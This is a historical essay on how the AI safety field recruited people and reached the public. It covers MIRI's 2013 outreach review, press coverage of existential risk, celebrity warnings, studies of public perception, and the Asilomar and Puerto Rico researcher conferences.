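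Few people got from an application or a workshop to a job at MIRI. The research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports 227 serious applications between June and December 2013. MIRI had judged 60 of the applicants promising and was still considering 47. Twenty-three of the promising applicants attended a workshop that year, and about half of them had had little or no previous contact with MIRI. MIRI expected to hire two of the year's 35 workshop participants. The review also credits a page of recommended courses on MIRI's website with enabling Soares to catch up in time.

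### MIRI's review of its 2013 outreach

Muehlhauser wrote MIRI's *2013 in Review* as six posts. In the first, on operations, he describes the whole review as personal and mostly qualitative, because the staff had not found numbers that tracked what they cared about. The post on outreach still gives many numbers, though Muehlhauser estimated the talk audiences from memory.

| Effort in 2013 | Scale | Result, according to MIRI |
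|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI risk at two universities and three technology companies | About 40 people at Stanford, 30 at Oxford, 20 at Facebook, 40 at Quixey and 15 at Heroku | No specific evidence of value, beyond contact with existing supporters |
| Talks on AI risk at the Effective Altruism Summit | About 50 people | Some donations |
| A relaunch party and a book launch | About 65 and 75 people, mostly close friends of MIRI | Kept supporters in touch; no major press stories |
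| Newsletter | 9,152 subscribers in January, 10,024 in late December | Slight growth |
| New website | 28,613 visitors a month, against 14,843 at the old address | Clearly worthwhile |
| Two ebooks of older writing | 1,379 purchases of one, at least 1,240 downloads of the other | Too early to tell |
| Posts on LessWrong | Six substantial posts | Hard to measure |
| Research and careers advice for the Centre for Effective Altruism | One researcher, Carl Shulman | More money and attention for long-term philanthropy |
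| New chapters of the novel, and paperbacks of its first 17 chapters | More than 2,500 paperbacks, given to schools, universities and companies | The commonest first contact |

The last result came from questions Muehlhauser usually asked when someone did something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or doing research. He asked how they had become involved and traced the story back to their first contact. The novel came up most often, followed by the Sequences. Talking to strangers about AI risk at networking events had produced "negligible value", although the staff had tried several ways of presenting the subject.

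Muehlhauser thought the two kinds of outreach attracted different people. In the Institute's early years, Yudkowsky appealed directly to anyone who would listen and drew an audience interested in future technology. When he made basic arguments to them, their replies resembled "the output of a free association task". The Sequences and the novel attracted people who wanted to reason better, and in MIRI's experience those people were more likely to do something useful once they heard the arguments about AI.

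For 2014, MIRI therefore planned more chapters, more paperbacks and an ebook of the Sequences, and planned to cut back on direct outreach. It made an exception for the forthcoming Hollywood film *Transcendence*, which offered a chance to "direct many eyeballs to our writings". The Institute had tried the same thing with *I, Robot* ten years earlier.

### How far to trust the tally

Muehlhauser published no counts, so the size of the novel's lead over the Sequences is unknown. He also counted a first contact only if it was with someone at MIRI, a close friend of MIRI's, or something one of them had produced. He would therefore have credited the novel with recruiting a donor who first read about the Singularity in a newspaper or a book by Kurzweil and picked up the novel a year later. His method could rank MIRI's own products against each other but not against outside sources.

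Soares's case shows how hard it can be to identify a first contact. His long account begins with the LessWrong articles he found while researching his website. But he has also recalled that he once followed the novel, and that news of it in late 2012 reminded him why LessWrong felt familiar. He could therefore count toward the total for either LessWrong or the novel.

The novel had also been online since 2010, whereas the talks had taken place within the past year, and Muehlhauser admitted that he had not really expected results from them so soon. Its audience was also much larger. The talks in the table reached about 195 people in total, and MIRI gave away more than twelve times that many paperbacks. A widely read text can easily be the most common first contact even if it persuades only a tiny share of its readers. The tally is therefore fairly good evidence that many of MIRI's helpers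 came through the novel, but much weaker evidence that a typical reader was more likely to help than a typical member of a lecture audience.

MIRI's other evidence for the novel has a similar problem. The paperback stops partway through chapter 17, and that chapter had unusually many visitors online. Muehlhauser's best guess was that the paperbacks sent 100 to 400 people a month to the novel's website. At 400 a month, the visitors would outnumber the known copies within seven months. That is possible if schools passed the books around, but the lower end of his range looks more likely.

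The tally fits what little is known about the Summit. Thousands of people had attended over seven years, but it was at best third among the first contacts Muehlhauser heard about. To its credit, MIRI also reported in the review that it could see almost no results from its lectures, although an organisation assessing itself has good reason to find that they worked. MIRI had less reason to judge the novel harshly, since it was paying Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote it, and Muehlhauser had himself come in through LessWrong.

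The review calls some indirect outreach "pretty cost-effective" but doesn't estimate how much money and time went into the Harry Potter novel. Printing probably accounted for less of this than Yudkowsky's time. At the end of 2013 he was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time staff, so during any month he spent on the novel, MIRI had no full-time researcher working on AI.

Interest in reasoning was probably a better filter than interest in gadgets, and the best support for this comes from the talks. Much the same talk on AI risk brought in donations at the Effective Altruism Summit but no visible donations from roughly 145 people elsewhere, which suggests that the audience mattered more than the presentation. However, people who attend a conference on effective altruism have already decided to give money away, so one would expect more donations from them whether or not they reason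 better. The length of the texts may matter too. Anyone who finishes the Sequences has spent many hours with Yudkowsky's way of thinking and has shown a willingness to read long arguments on a screen, as MIRI's researchers did in their work. MIRI's evidence can't separate the effect of interest in reasoning from the effects of patience, generosity or long exposure to Yudkowsky.

Muehlhauser was collecting more complete data at the time and expected it to change his conclusions slightly. Open Philanthropy asked a larger group similar questions in 2020.

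### The price of a separate community

People who learned the subject from one website also learned its vocabulary, its reading list and its view of which problems mattered. MIRI noticed some of the consequences early. In his review of the year's research, Muehlhauser wrote that he had found earlier related work on every open problem Yudkowsky had described. For one of these, how to get agents to cooperate rationally with agents like themselves, the earliest work he listed was from 1966. He did not think the older work had solved the problems, but he welcomed the discovery because it meant MIRI could present its research in terms academics would recognise. It also meant that MIRI's researchers risked repeating work that others had already published.

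The top researchers MIRI wanted as collaborators most often complained that its work was too informal, or too unclear to be worth the effort of understanding. The 35 people at its 2013 workshops included 15 with doctorates but only three with faculty posts, and almost all were under 30. The online route had brought in bright young people who had time to study, but hardly anyone with experience of getting a result through peer review.

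Muehlhauser argued for the separation in the same review. He said that a mathematician writing for a journal can spend all day on something very close to what MIRI cares about and still produce nothing useful to it, and that the people who had contributed most were those who thought about AI safety while they worked. If that's right, the research depended partly on a shared outlook, and MIRI could not simply have hired established academics and left them to it.

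The fullest academic criticism of this arrangement is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Los Angeles, and four colleagues from her time at Princeton. An epistemic culture is a community's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. According to a seminar notice from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work in progress, the researchers analysed four kinds of activity: online community-building through forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The paper opens with an imagined student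 who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading safety papers posted to the same forums. Soares followed a similar path, going from LessWrong to MIRI and then writing about it on LessWrong.

Ahmed gave Hendrix (2024) the background in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had noticed a tightly clustered group at AI events. When the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried began to fund the group heavily in 2022, she wanted to record how its ideas were spreading. She especially criticized the lack of disclosure. She and her colleagues had seen people on the forums advise one another not to mention that a project was connected to effective altruism.

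That complaint is relevant to indirect outreach in general, which works by offering people something else first. Soares read the Sequences without suspecting that they were leading anywhere. The Institute openly described LessWrong as a place to recruit, but a pupil given a free Harry Potter paperback at school would not necessarily have known why a charity concerned with AI was giving it away.

Ahmed's study shows how the community's parts fit together better than it shows how unusual they are. Most specialised fields have their own venues, friendships and favourite funders, and a description of one field cannot establish whether it is more closed than the rest. The paper accuses the community of insularity, so it is awkward that its own review was also rather closed. It appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday whose authors reviewed one another's work. One of the editors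 told Hendrix that earlier reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative or too generalising. The editors thought those reviewers were protecting their own community from criticism, and they may have been right.

People inside the field, who had less reason to exaggerate, have made the same charge. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Some wanted more contact with academia. Another complaint was about off-putting jargon, such as "HPMOR", the usual abbreviation for Yudkowsky's novel. The novel had brought many people into the field, but references to it now put off newcomers who did not know it. Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things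 their way.

LessWrong readers argued over the findings in the comments on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*. One agreed with the findings about academia, admitting that he had not really understood how research worked until he attended a major machine-learning conference the year before. But he defended the jargon and attributed the insularity to "a trauma response from being ignored by the scientific establishment". Another reader pointed out that the interviews showed how many people raised each problem but not how many would have disagreed, so a complaint made by two or three people might be a minority view.

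Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the most balanced recent assessment. The magazine's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of the field. The article lists speed and freedom as benefits of insularity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had worked at MIRI in 2013, says hiring someone he already knows saves him from vetting a "random person from the internet", a description that fits LessWrong's early recruits.

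This route into the field has meant less outside scrutiny and less trust from academics. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, once asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, since it means they no longer missed having outside readers. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers from the safety world keep rediscovering existing methods, much as Muehlhauser found in 2013. Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work internally, compares academics' wariness of the field to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

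It is hard to measure how much scrutiny the field has lost. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded a pilot sample of ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations openly. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, because nobody has had time to attempt one, and the pilot had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, so the result is less damning than it sounds. Mainstream researchers have also come to rely less on slow peer review. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference begins.

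The suspicion may be fading, at least among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. These students can enter the field through a supervisor or formal training without having read Yudkowsky.

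## Newspapers, magazines and celebrity warnings

When MIRI cut back its public outreach in 2013, it was counting on Oxford and Cambridge to get into the newspapers more easily than it could. A national newspaper could reach more people in a morning than the Summit had in seven years, but researchers had little say in what it printed. Their argument about machines with badly chosen goals had barely changed in a decade, so editors usually needed a new reason to cover it, such as a conference, a new book or a remark by somebody famous. Editors also chose the angle, which was usually immortality or killer robots.

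*Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, describes how such a frame takes hold. Reporters like a contrast, such as "staid old Cambridge looking at wild future threats". They illustrate it with whatever image of automation gone wrong their readers already know, even when the researchers have explained that the real threat is different. Other outlets copy the story and distort it a little further, and the next reporter learns about the subject from the copies. Many readers then decide from the surface of the story that the idea is silly and never reach the argument. The post's remedy is to lead people slowly from one sensible claim to the next, much as Yudkowsky was trying to do with the Sequences, but a news story is too short for that.

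### Immortality on the cover of TIME

Ray Kurzweil was an easy story for reporters at the Singularity Summits because he was famous and intended to live for hundreds of years. Otherwise, they wrote for their usual readers. Myers, reporting on the 2009 Summit for the business magazine Forbes, asked "where's the money in AI?" A Scientific American reporter at a Summit in New York introduced the philosopher David Chalmers by assuring readers that he "was not, in fact, insane". After the New York Times covered the movement, Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* warned readers against the whole idea, which its writer nicknamed the "rapture of the geeks". Its examples included Kurzweil's plan, as the Times had reported it, to resurrect his father. Readers could reject all of this without encountering the Singularity Institute's argument about goals.

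The largest piece of coverage was Lev Grossman's cover story in TIME, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, dates the issue to 21 February 2011. MIRI's page on the Summit dates it to 2010, perhaps because Grossman drew on "last summer's Singularity Summit" (quoted from a copy of the article on Issuu). On its contents page, TIME welcomed readers to "the Singularity movement" in the line below the headline. Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* judged the article respectful and noted that it concentrated on Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing. The biologist Dennis Bray was one of the few dissenters Grossman found at the Summit.

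Supporters were pleased. The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) appeared on 10 February, so copies of TIME were evidently on sale well before the cover date. But the movement TIME had introduced was mostly about living longer and merging with machines, and it is hard to find anyone who came into AI safety through the cover. Muehlhauser and Soares came through LessWrong, and MIRI's tally of first contacts did not include outside sources such as magazines. The cover may have prepared some readers to take the subject seriously later, but nobody recorded such an effect.

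The press kept presenting the Summit as an event about immortality until the Institute sold it. Mic's *Human Immortality*, a report on the 2012 event by the data scientist Hamdan Azhar, has a section headed "Friendly AI is the key to saving the world", but only one paragraph of it is about AI safety. That paragraph summarises Muehlhauser's talk, in which he admitted that advanced AI was unlikely to suit humanity's goals by default. The rest of the section covers Temple Grandin on getting children into science and Steven Pinker on the decline of violence. When a man in his sixties asked Kurzweil, "Do you think we'll make it?", Azhar got chills, and realised after a few seconds that the man was asking about immortality. The report reflected the programme fairly, since only one of the fifteen talks was plainly about AI risk. The organisers chose the speakers, so they share the blame for the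 press's focus on immortality.

### Cambridge's "Terminator centre"

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began with a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared the cab with Jaan Tallinn and asked what he was working on. Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds, and that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew of the intelligence explosion but had never met anybody who found it so pressing, "let alone anyone with their feet so firmly on the ground", Price (2013) wrote in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a New York Times essay. At Cambridge he introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, an astronomer who had likened belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, and the three of them founded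 the centre.

Price had heard the argument before but did not pursue it until someone he respected told him in person that it mattered. Press coverage seldom has that effect, and the treatment of Tallinn's remark suggests why. In a University of Cambridge press release in November 2012, Price recalled that Tallinn thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer only "in his pessimistic moments". The Register, a tabloid-style technology site, ran the headline "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer", which dropped the qualification and applied Tallinn's fear about himself to its readers. Two months later Price told New York Times readers that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn was in the taxi, and that Tallinn was not always so gloomy himself.

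The press release opens with Good's 1965 paper and quotes Price on a possible "Pandora's box" moment. In an argument close to the paperclip one, he also compares people to gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their environment, not because we are actively hostile to them. The release does not mention the *Terminator* films, but the press coverage did. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) described robots taking over the world "Terminator style", ITPro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* referred to a "Terminator-style threat", and another outlet announced a "Terminator centre". The university was partly responsible for this framing, because its writer had brought up extinction and Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* before any journalist did.

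LessWrong readers collected the stories in the thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). One reader counted 16, of which 8 had a picture from the *Terminator* films and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist's had no such picture and no reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*. Google News listed 119 sources at the time, and the person who started the thread had picked out a few, perhaps for their absurdity, so these proportions may be too high for the coverage as a whole. Among the sober stories, the Associated Press's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) included the comparison with other animals, and New Scientist's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) listed escaped robots alongside nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change.

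A project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), who was in touch with the Cambridge group, told the thread that the burst of coverage came from a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign the group had run that week. He added that the centre had no employees and was still looking for seed funding. The campaign could introduce readers to the field, but the centre had no jobs yet for those who wanted to work there. The project manager was still cheerful, because he thought it helped to get the term "existential risk" into circulation.

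The researchers learned to choose their reporters. A commenter from the Cambridge centre said under *[LINK] Article in the Guardian about CSER, mentions MIRI and paperclip AI* that FHI had been keeping a list of "safe hands" journalists for a couple of years, and that its coverage had become better and less erratic as a result. But the method did not always work, and for this article the Guardian sent a writer who disliked technology because of what social media does to good values to interview people worried about extinction. Writing the piece oneself worked better. Price's essay for the New York Times explained the danger with an automated furniture factory that takes over resources people need to survive, and a reader in *[LINK] NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* praised him for leaving out the films.

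In a later submission to the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, Cambridge credited CSER's staff with advising new research centres and donors and with setting up a parliamentary group on future generations. Universities write these submissions to win funding, so the account probably exaggerates somewhat. Even if it is accurate, the achievements were the work of people the centre eventually hired, and the 2012 headlines helped only a little, by making the centre known.

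### Hawking, Musk and *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer of 2014. In August Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. The Guardian reported this under the headline "Elon Musk: artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat", which left out that he was guessing. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

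These stories ran because a famous person had given a warning, and they relied on that person's reputation in place of an argument. They gave readers who didn't already trust Hawking no reason to worry. Bostrom's book made the argument in full, and the warnings led people to it. The book became a New York Times bestseller and got good reviews in the Financial Times, the Economist and elsewhere.

Muehlhauser, then still MIRI's director, tried to correct misconceptions about AI risk in an article for the World Economic Forum, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. The Forum illustrated it with a photograph of a humanoid robot's hand at a switchboard. Muehlhauser wrote that the case for worrying did not depend on AI arriving soon, and that he and Bostrom expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did. He also argued that the harm would be a side effect,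 as in the paperclip story, rather than the result of a machine "waking up" and turning on its makers. He reported a survey in which the most cited AI scientists gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%.

People were already arguing that October about whether any of this brought in researchers. One such argument appears in *Tumblr on MIRI*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, whose writer had once done odd jobs for MIRI. His opponent, a physicist working in machine learning who posted as su3su2u1, granted that MIRI was good at publicity and fundraising but thought these would never reach the people who mattered: "Popular books aren't the way to get researchers to notice you." On this view, even articles about AI risk by every famous cosmologist in the world would be worthless if AI researchers paid no attention. As a test, su3su2u1 proposed looking at whom those researchers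 cite.

The blogger compared the publicity to Al Gore's film about climate change. Gore needed to persuade politicians and climate scientists more than cinema audiences, but persuading the audiences was a necessary first step. The blogger also noted that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, two of the best-known people in AI, devoted three pages of their textbook to the possibility that success in AI would end the human race. This is good evidence that some experts took the worry seriously, but poor evidence that celebrity warnings had an effect, because that edition came out years before Musk and Hawking spoke.

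His best evidence was a passage from MIRI's plan for 2014. MIRI had heard that AI researchers were starting to ask, "What could my students and I do about it?" It credited this to successful outreach and to Russell's conversations at AI conferences. If the report was accurate, publicity had helped some researchers who had heard of the problem to take it seriously, but they then got stuck because they had nothing to work on. But MIRI gave no names or numbers, and it wrote the plan partway through the year, before Hawking's interview and perhaps before Musk's remarks. Russell's conversations may also have accounted for most of the change.

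The warnings annoyed some researchers. Oren Etzioni, a prominent one, complained about the news coverage and blamed Bostrom for it, which drew the reply *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* in MIT Technology Review. The warnings also did little to explain the argument behind them. When Musk warned a meeting of American state governors in 2017, three years after *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Don Howard replied with a blog post, *Apocalyptomania*, that treated the case for alarm as a mixture of Kurzweil and the *Terminator*. In Howard's summary, machines will outstrip us, as Kurzweil predicts, and then decide to keep people as pets or exterminate them as a threat. Howard remarks that the people giving the warning rarely spell out this case.

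### Wait But Why

Tim Urban's essay on the blog Wait But Why, published in two long instalments in January 2015, avoided some of these problems. Urban, who was neither an AI researcher nor a celebrity, wrote for general readers and illustrated his posts with stick figures. He drew on both Kurzweil and Bostrom and combined hopeful and fearful sensation, as in the second instalment's subtitle, "Our Immortality or Extinction".

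But Urban had room to explain the idea. His version of the paperclip machine is Turry, a robot arm that a small company builds to write friendly notes by hand. Its makers tell it to write as many as it can and to keep improving. It becomes far more intelligent than they are, kills everyone, and goes on writing notes. A reader who finishes the story understands why a machine with no ill will might be dangerous. Few readers of the Cambridge coverage can have understood this. In a sitting or two, Urban's readers could both hear of the idea and come to take it seriously, which usually took a newspaper article and then months on LessWrong.

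Like the newspaper coverage, the essay offered readers no next step, such as a workshop or a job opening. Interested readers had to find one themselves, so any recruits it produced can probably be identified only by asking people in the field how they first heard of the problem.

### Measuring the fear of lost control

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) is the best check on whether the press is as obsessed with killer robots as the headlines collected by annoyed researchers suggest. Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles, published from January 1986 to May 2016, and found a little over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI, and tick any hopes and fears it expressed from a list.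 They counted a fear if even one worker ticked it.

Fear of losing control of AI came up 231 times in thirty years, in fewer than 3% of the paragraphs. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. But the share of AI articles that mentioned this fear had more than tripled since the 1980s. AI coverage had also grown steeply since late 2009, so readers were encountering the fear much more often.

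The rise in coverage began about five years before the celebrities spoke, so they cannot have started it. Fast and Horvitz are unsure of the cause, but they mention progress in neural networks and a front-page story about a 2009 meeting at Asilomar, where AI researchers discussed the long-term future of their field. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he had a personal connection to one of the possible causes. By 2015, the newspaper's articles on the dangers of AI did rely on Musk and Hawking, and one article attributed its two main worries to them.

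These numbers are less reliable than they look, because counting a case when just one worker ticked it finds more real cases but also includes false ones. When the researchers checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticks were wrong. They did not publish the same check for loss of control, and there were so few mentions over the three decades that a handful of errors could noticeably change a year's figure. However, they found a similar upward trend on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015, using software trained on the newspaper data.

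The study's definition of the fear is a bigger problem. The researchers illustrated "loss of control" with Skynet, the computer system behind the Terminators, and with the film *Ex Machina*. A paragraph about robot armies and a careful account of the paperclip problem would therefore fall into the same category, so the study cannot show whether explanations of the risk improved as mentions of it grew. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that lurid fear dominated serious newspapers. In the New York Times, at least, most articles about AI were hopeful or practical, and the association between AI and science fiction had peaked in the early 1990s.

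### Whether famous names moved governments

The sociologist Vassilis Galanos thinks the warnings had a large effect on politicians. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) compiled a chronology of public statements between 2014 and 2018 in which prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs presented AI as an existential threat, then traced their influence on government documents in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Galanos argues that AI experts were largely missing from the debate and recommends that policymakers include them.

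The doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) defines an "expanding expert" as a core scientist who uses prestige earned in one field to become a spokesperson in another. Hawking fits this definition exactly, since he was a cosmologist whom journalists treated as an authority on computers. Musk fits it less well because his prestige came from business.

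The main evidence for an effect on policy is three October 2016 reports from a House of Commons committee, the European Parliament and the White House. All three called for close attention to the ethics and law of AI and robotics. Galanos saw the influence of famous commentators on existential harm in these reports, and found that their drafters had consulted few AI specialists. Other scholars thought the three bodies had probably worked independently and were all responding to the revival of AI itself, but Galanos suspects that something else connected them.

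The simpler explanation seems to me at least as good on this evidence.

The reports came out after the warnings, but they also followed several years of striking progress in AI, so the timing alone cannot show which prompted them. The White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, which is odd if Hawking and Musk were shaping its conclusions. Russell, whose textbook trained many of the specialists, was also giving much the same warning in 2014, so the alarm did not come only from non-experts. When Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019, they complained that policymakers left them out but showed little will to take part. Famous outsiders may have helped to put AI on the agenda partly because specialists stayed away.

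Galanos has since extended the analysis to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in a talk titled *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*. Hinton is a harder case for the theory because his authority comes from his work in AI, not from another field.

### The return to mass communication

MIRI changed its priorities again in 2023. It now thought research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time, while the reaction to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, suggested that governments might listen. Its first priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, followed by explaining the danger to a broad audience, and then research.

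The Summit had been partly a way to find a small number of able people and donors to pay them. A campaign for a treaty needs the support of voters and ministers, most of whom will never work on AI safety, so it can succeed without recruiting any researchers. It could even discourage recruitment. One objection at the time was that MIRI would fail to persuade governments while convincing potential researchers that their work was hopeless.

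TIME, which had put immortality on its cover in 2011, published an essay by Yudkowsky in March 2023 calling for a worldwide shutdown of the largest AI training runs. In September 2025 he and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title leads with catastrophe, as the worst headlines of 2012 did. But it states what Yudkowsky and Soares believe and argue for in the book, so they are harder to accuse of sensationalism than editors who used *Terminator* pictures. Publications still use those pictures, and Yudkowsky still complains about them.

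Campaigners have also become more deliberate in their use of famous names. ControlAI, a British group that lobbies for limits on powerful AI, gives advice on this in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. It recommends that campaigners quote a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, hand over the list of signatories, and explain who Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio are. These two and the heads of the leading AI companies, who also signed, know the subject, which answers Galanos's main complaint about 2014. Some politicians still notice the celebrities, remarking "Oh, there's even Bill Gates" as they read the list.

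The method has had some visible results. On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether Britain should propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had asked the question, began by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to Hansard's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). The debate was short and did not bind the government, but it connects a campaign to an event in Parliament more directly than anything in the record for 2014 to 2016.

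The latest surge of attention began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher rather than a celebrity, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that month that public attention to AI risk had risen sharply. A resignation gives journalists a good occasion for a story, and readers can understand why an employee's leaving in protest might matter without a reference to a film.

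It is unknown whether more people then tried to enter the field. Applications to training programmes in the months before and after each event would be the obvious measure, but no programme appears to have published such figures for Coxon's resignation, the 2025 book or the warnings of 2014. Applications to MATS rose twentyfold over three years, but AI systems also improved greatly and safety jobs multiplied in that time, so the rise cannot be credited to any one headline.

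## Invitation-only conferences for established AI researchers

The Summits, blogs and newspapers had mostly failed to bring in established AI researchers. Small invitation-only meetings did better. Their hosts, whom AI researchers already respected, chose the guests, kept reporters out and tried to end with a document the field could accept. The most successful of these meetings took place in January 2015, and money to act on its document followed within two weeks.

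### Asilomar, February 2009

Established AI researchers organized the first of these meetings. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI. In 2008 he set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI research and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel met at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI lists 25 members, 19 of whom appear in a photograph from the meeting. The members included Sebastian Thrun, who had talked about his self-driving car at the first Summit. Nobody on the list worked for the Singularity Institute or FHI.

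Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly for its symbolism. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The biologists had recently paused their experiments and needed answers quickly, but AI researchers felt no such urgency. Horvitz and Selman acknowledged in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that many found the field's progress somewhat disappointing.

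One of the panel's three subgroups considered the Singularity. Its members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a "coming singularity", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on nearer problems. Horvitz and Selman wanted scientists to explain why they felt comfortable, but their interim report doesn't give any reasons. The panel did agree that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and the organisers of the 2015 meeting later asked for something similar.

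Ray Kurzweil may have helped bring about the panel. Some members thought there was a sense of urgency among non-experts when they met, and the co-chairs cited his book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it as examples. The leaders of AI research knew of his hopeful predictions and responded with a plan to calm people down.

The panel was less united than its report suggests. *The Singularity* (2009), a computer scientist's blog post, describes a conversation with David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on pace and control. McAllester said that machines might outthink people within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually, while the blogger thought they never would.

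Six panellists presented the findings to other researchers on 15 July, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009), a large international AI conference. Later that month the New York Times ran a front-page story headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", nearly the opposite of what the panel had concluded. The blogger, who knew several of the panellists, thought the story read a bit like bad science fiction. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* also lists a New Scientist article from the same week, "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" Both articles appeared before the panel's interim report, which is dated August.

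The meeting produced no grants programme, and its effects came slowly. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) wrote that the panel led to that study, a Stanford project meant to examine AI's effects for a century. He wrote this before the Puerto Rico conference, so at least one senior researcher was already making long-term plans by then.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

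Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with three others in 2014. Its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The eleven-member organising committee included Horvitz and Selman, the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the president of IJCAI and all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. The committee's standing in the field gave researchers who would have ignored a letter from the Singularity Institute good reason to answer FLI's invitation.

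The organisers banned the media and did not let anyone share another guest's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They also kept the event quiet until it was over, as a LessWrong reader noted in *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*. Guests could therefore spend a weekend discussing the subject without the risk of appearing in a news story about the *Terminator*.

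The programme had five sessions of about three hours:

- an overview of law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future
- the economic effects of AI
- how and when people might create human-level AI
- "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"
- law and ethics

On two afternoons, guests also had more than two hours to meet in small groups on the beach. Nick Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on its panel. The Puerto Rico program covered AI risk alongside jobs and legal liability, whereas the Summits had covered it alongside immortality. AI researchers and their employers already had reasons to discuss jobs and liability, and Google's general counsel was on the law panel.

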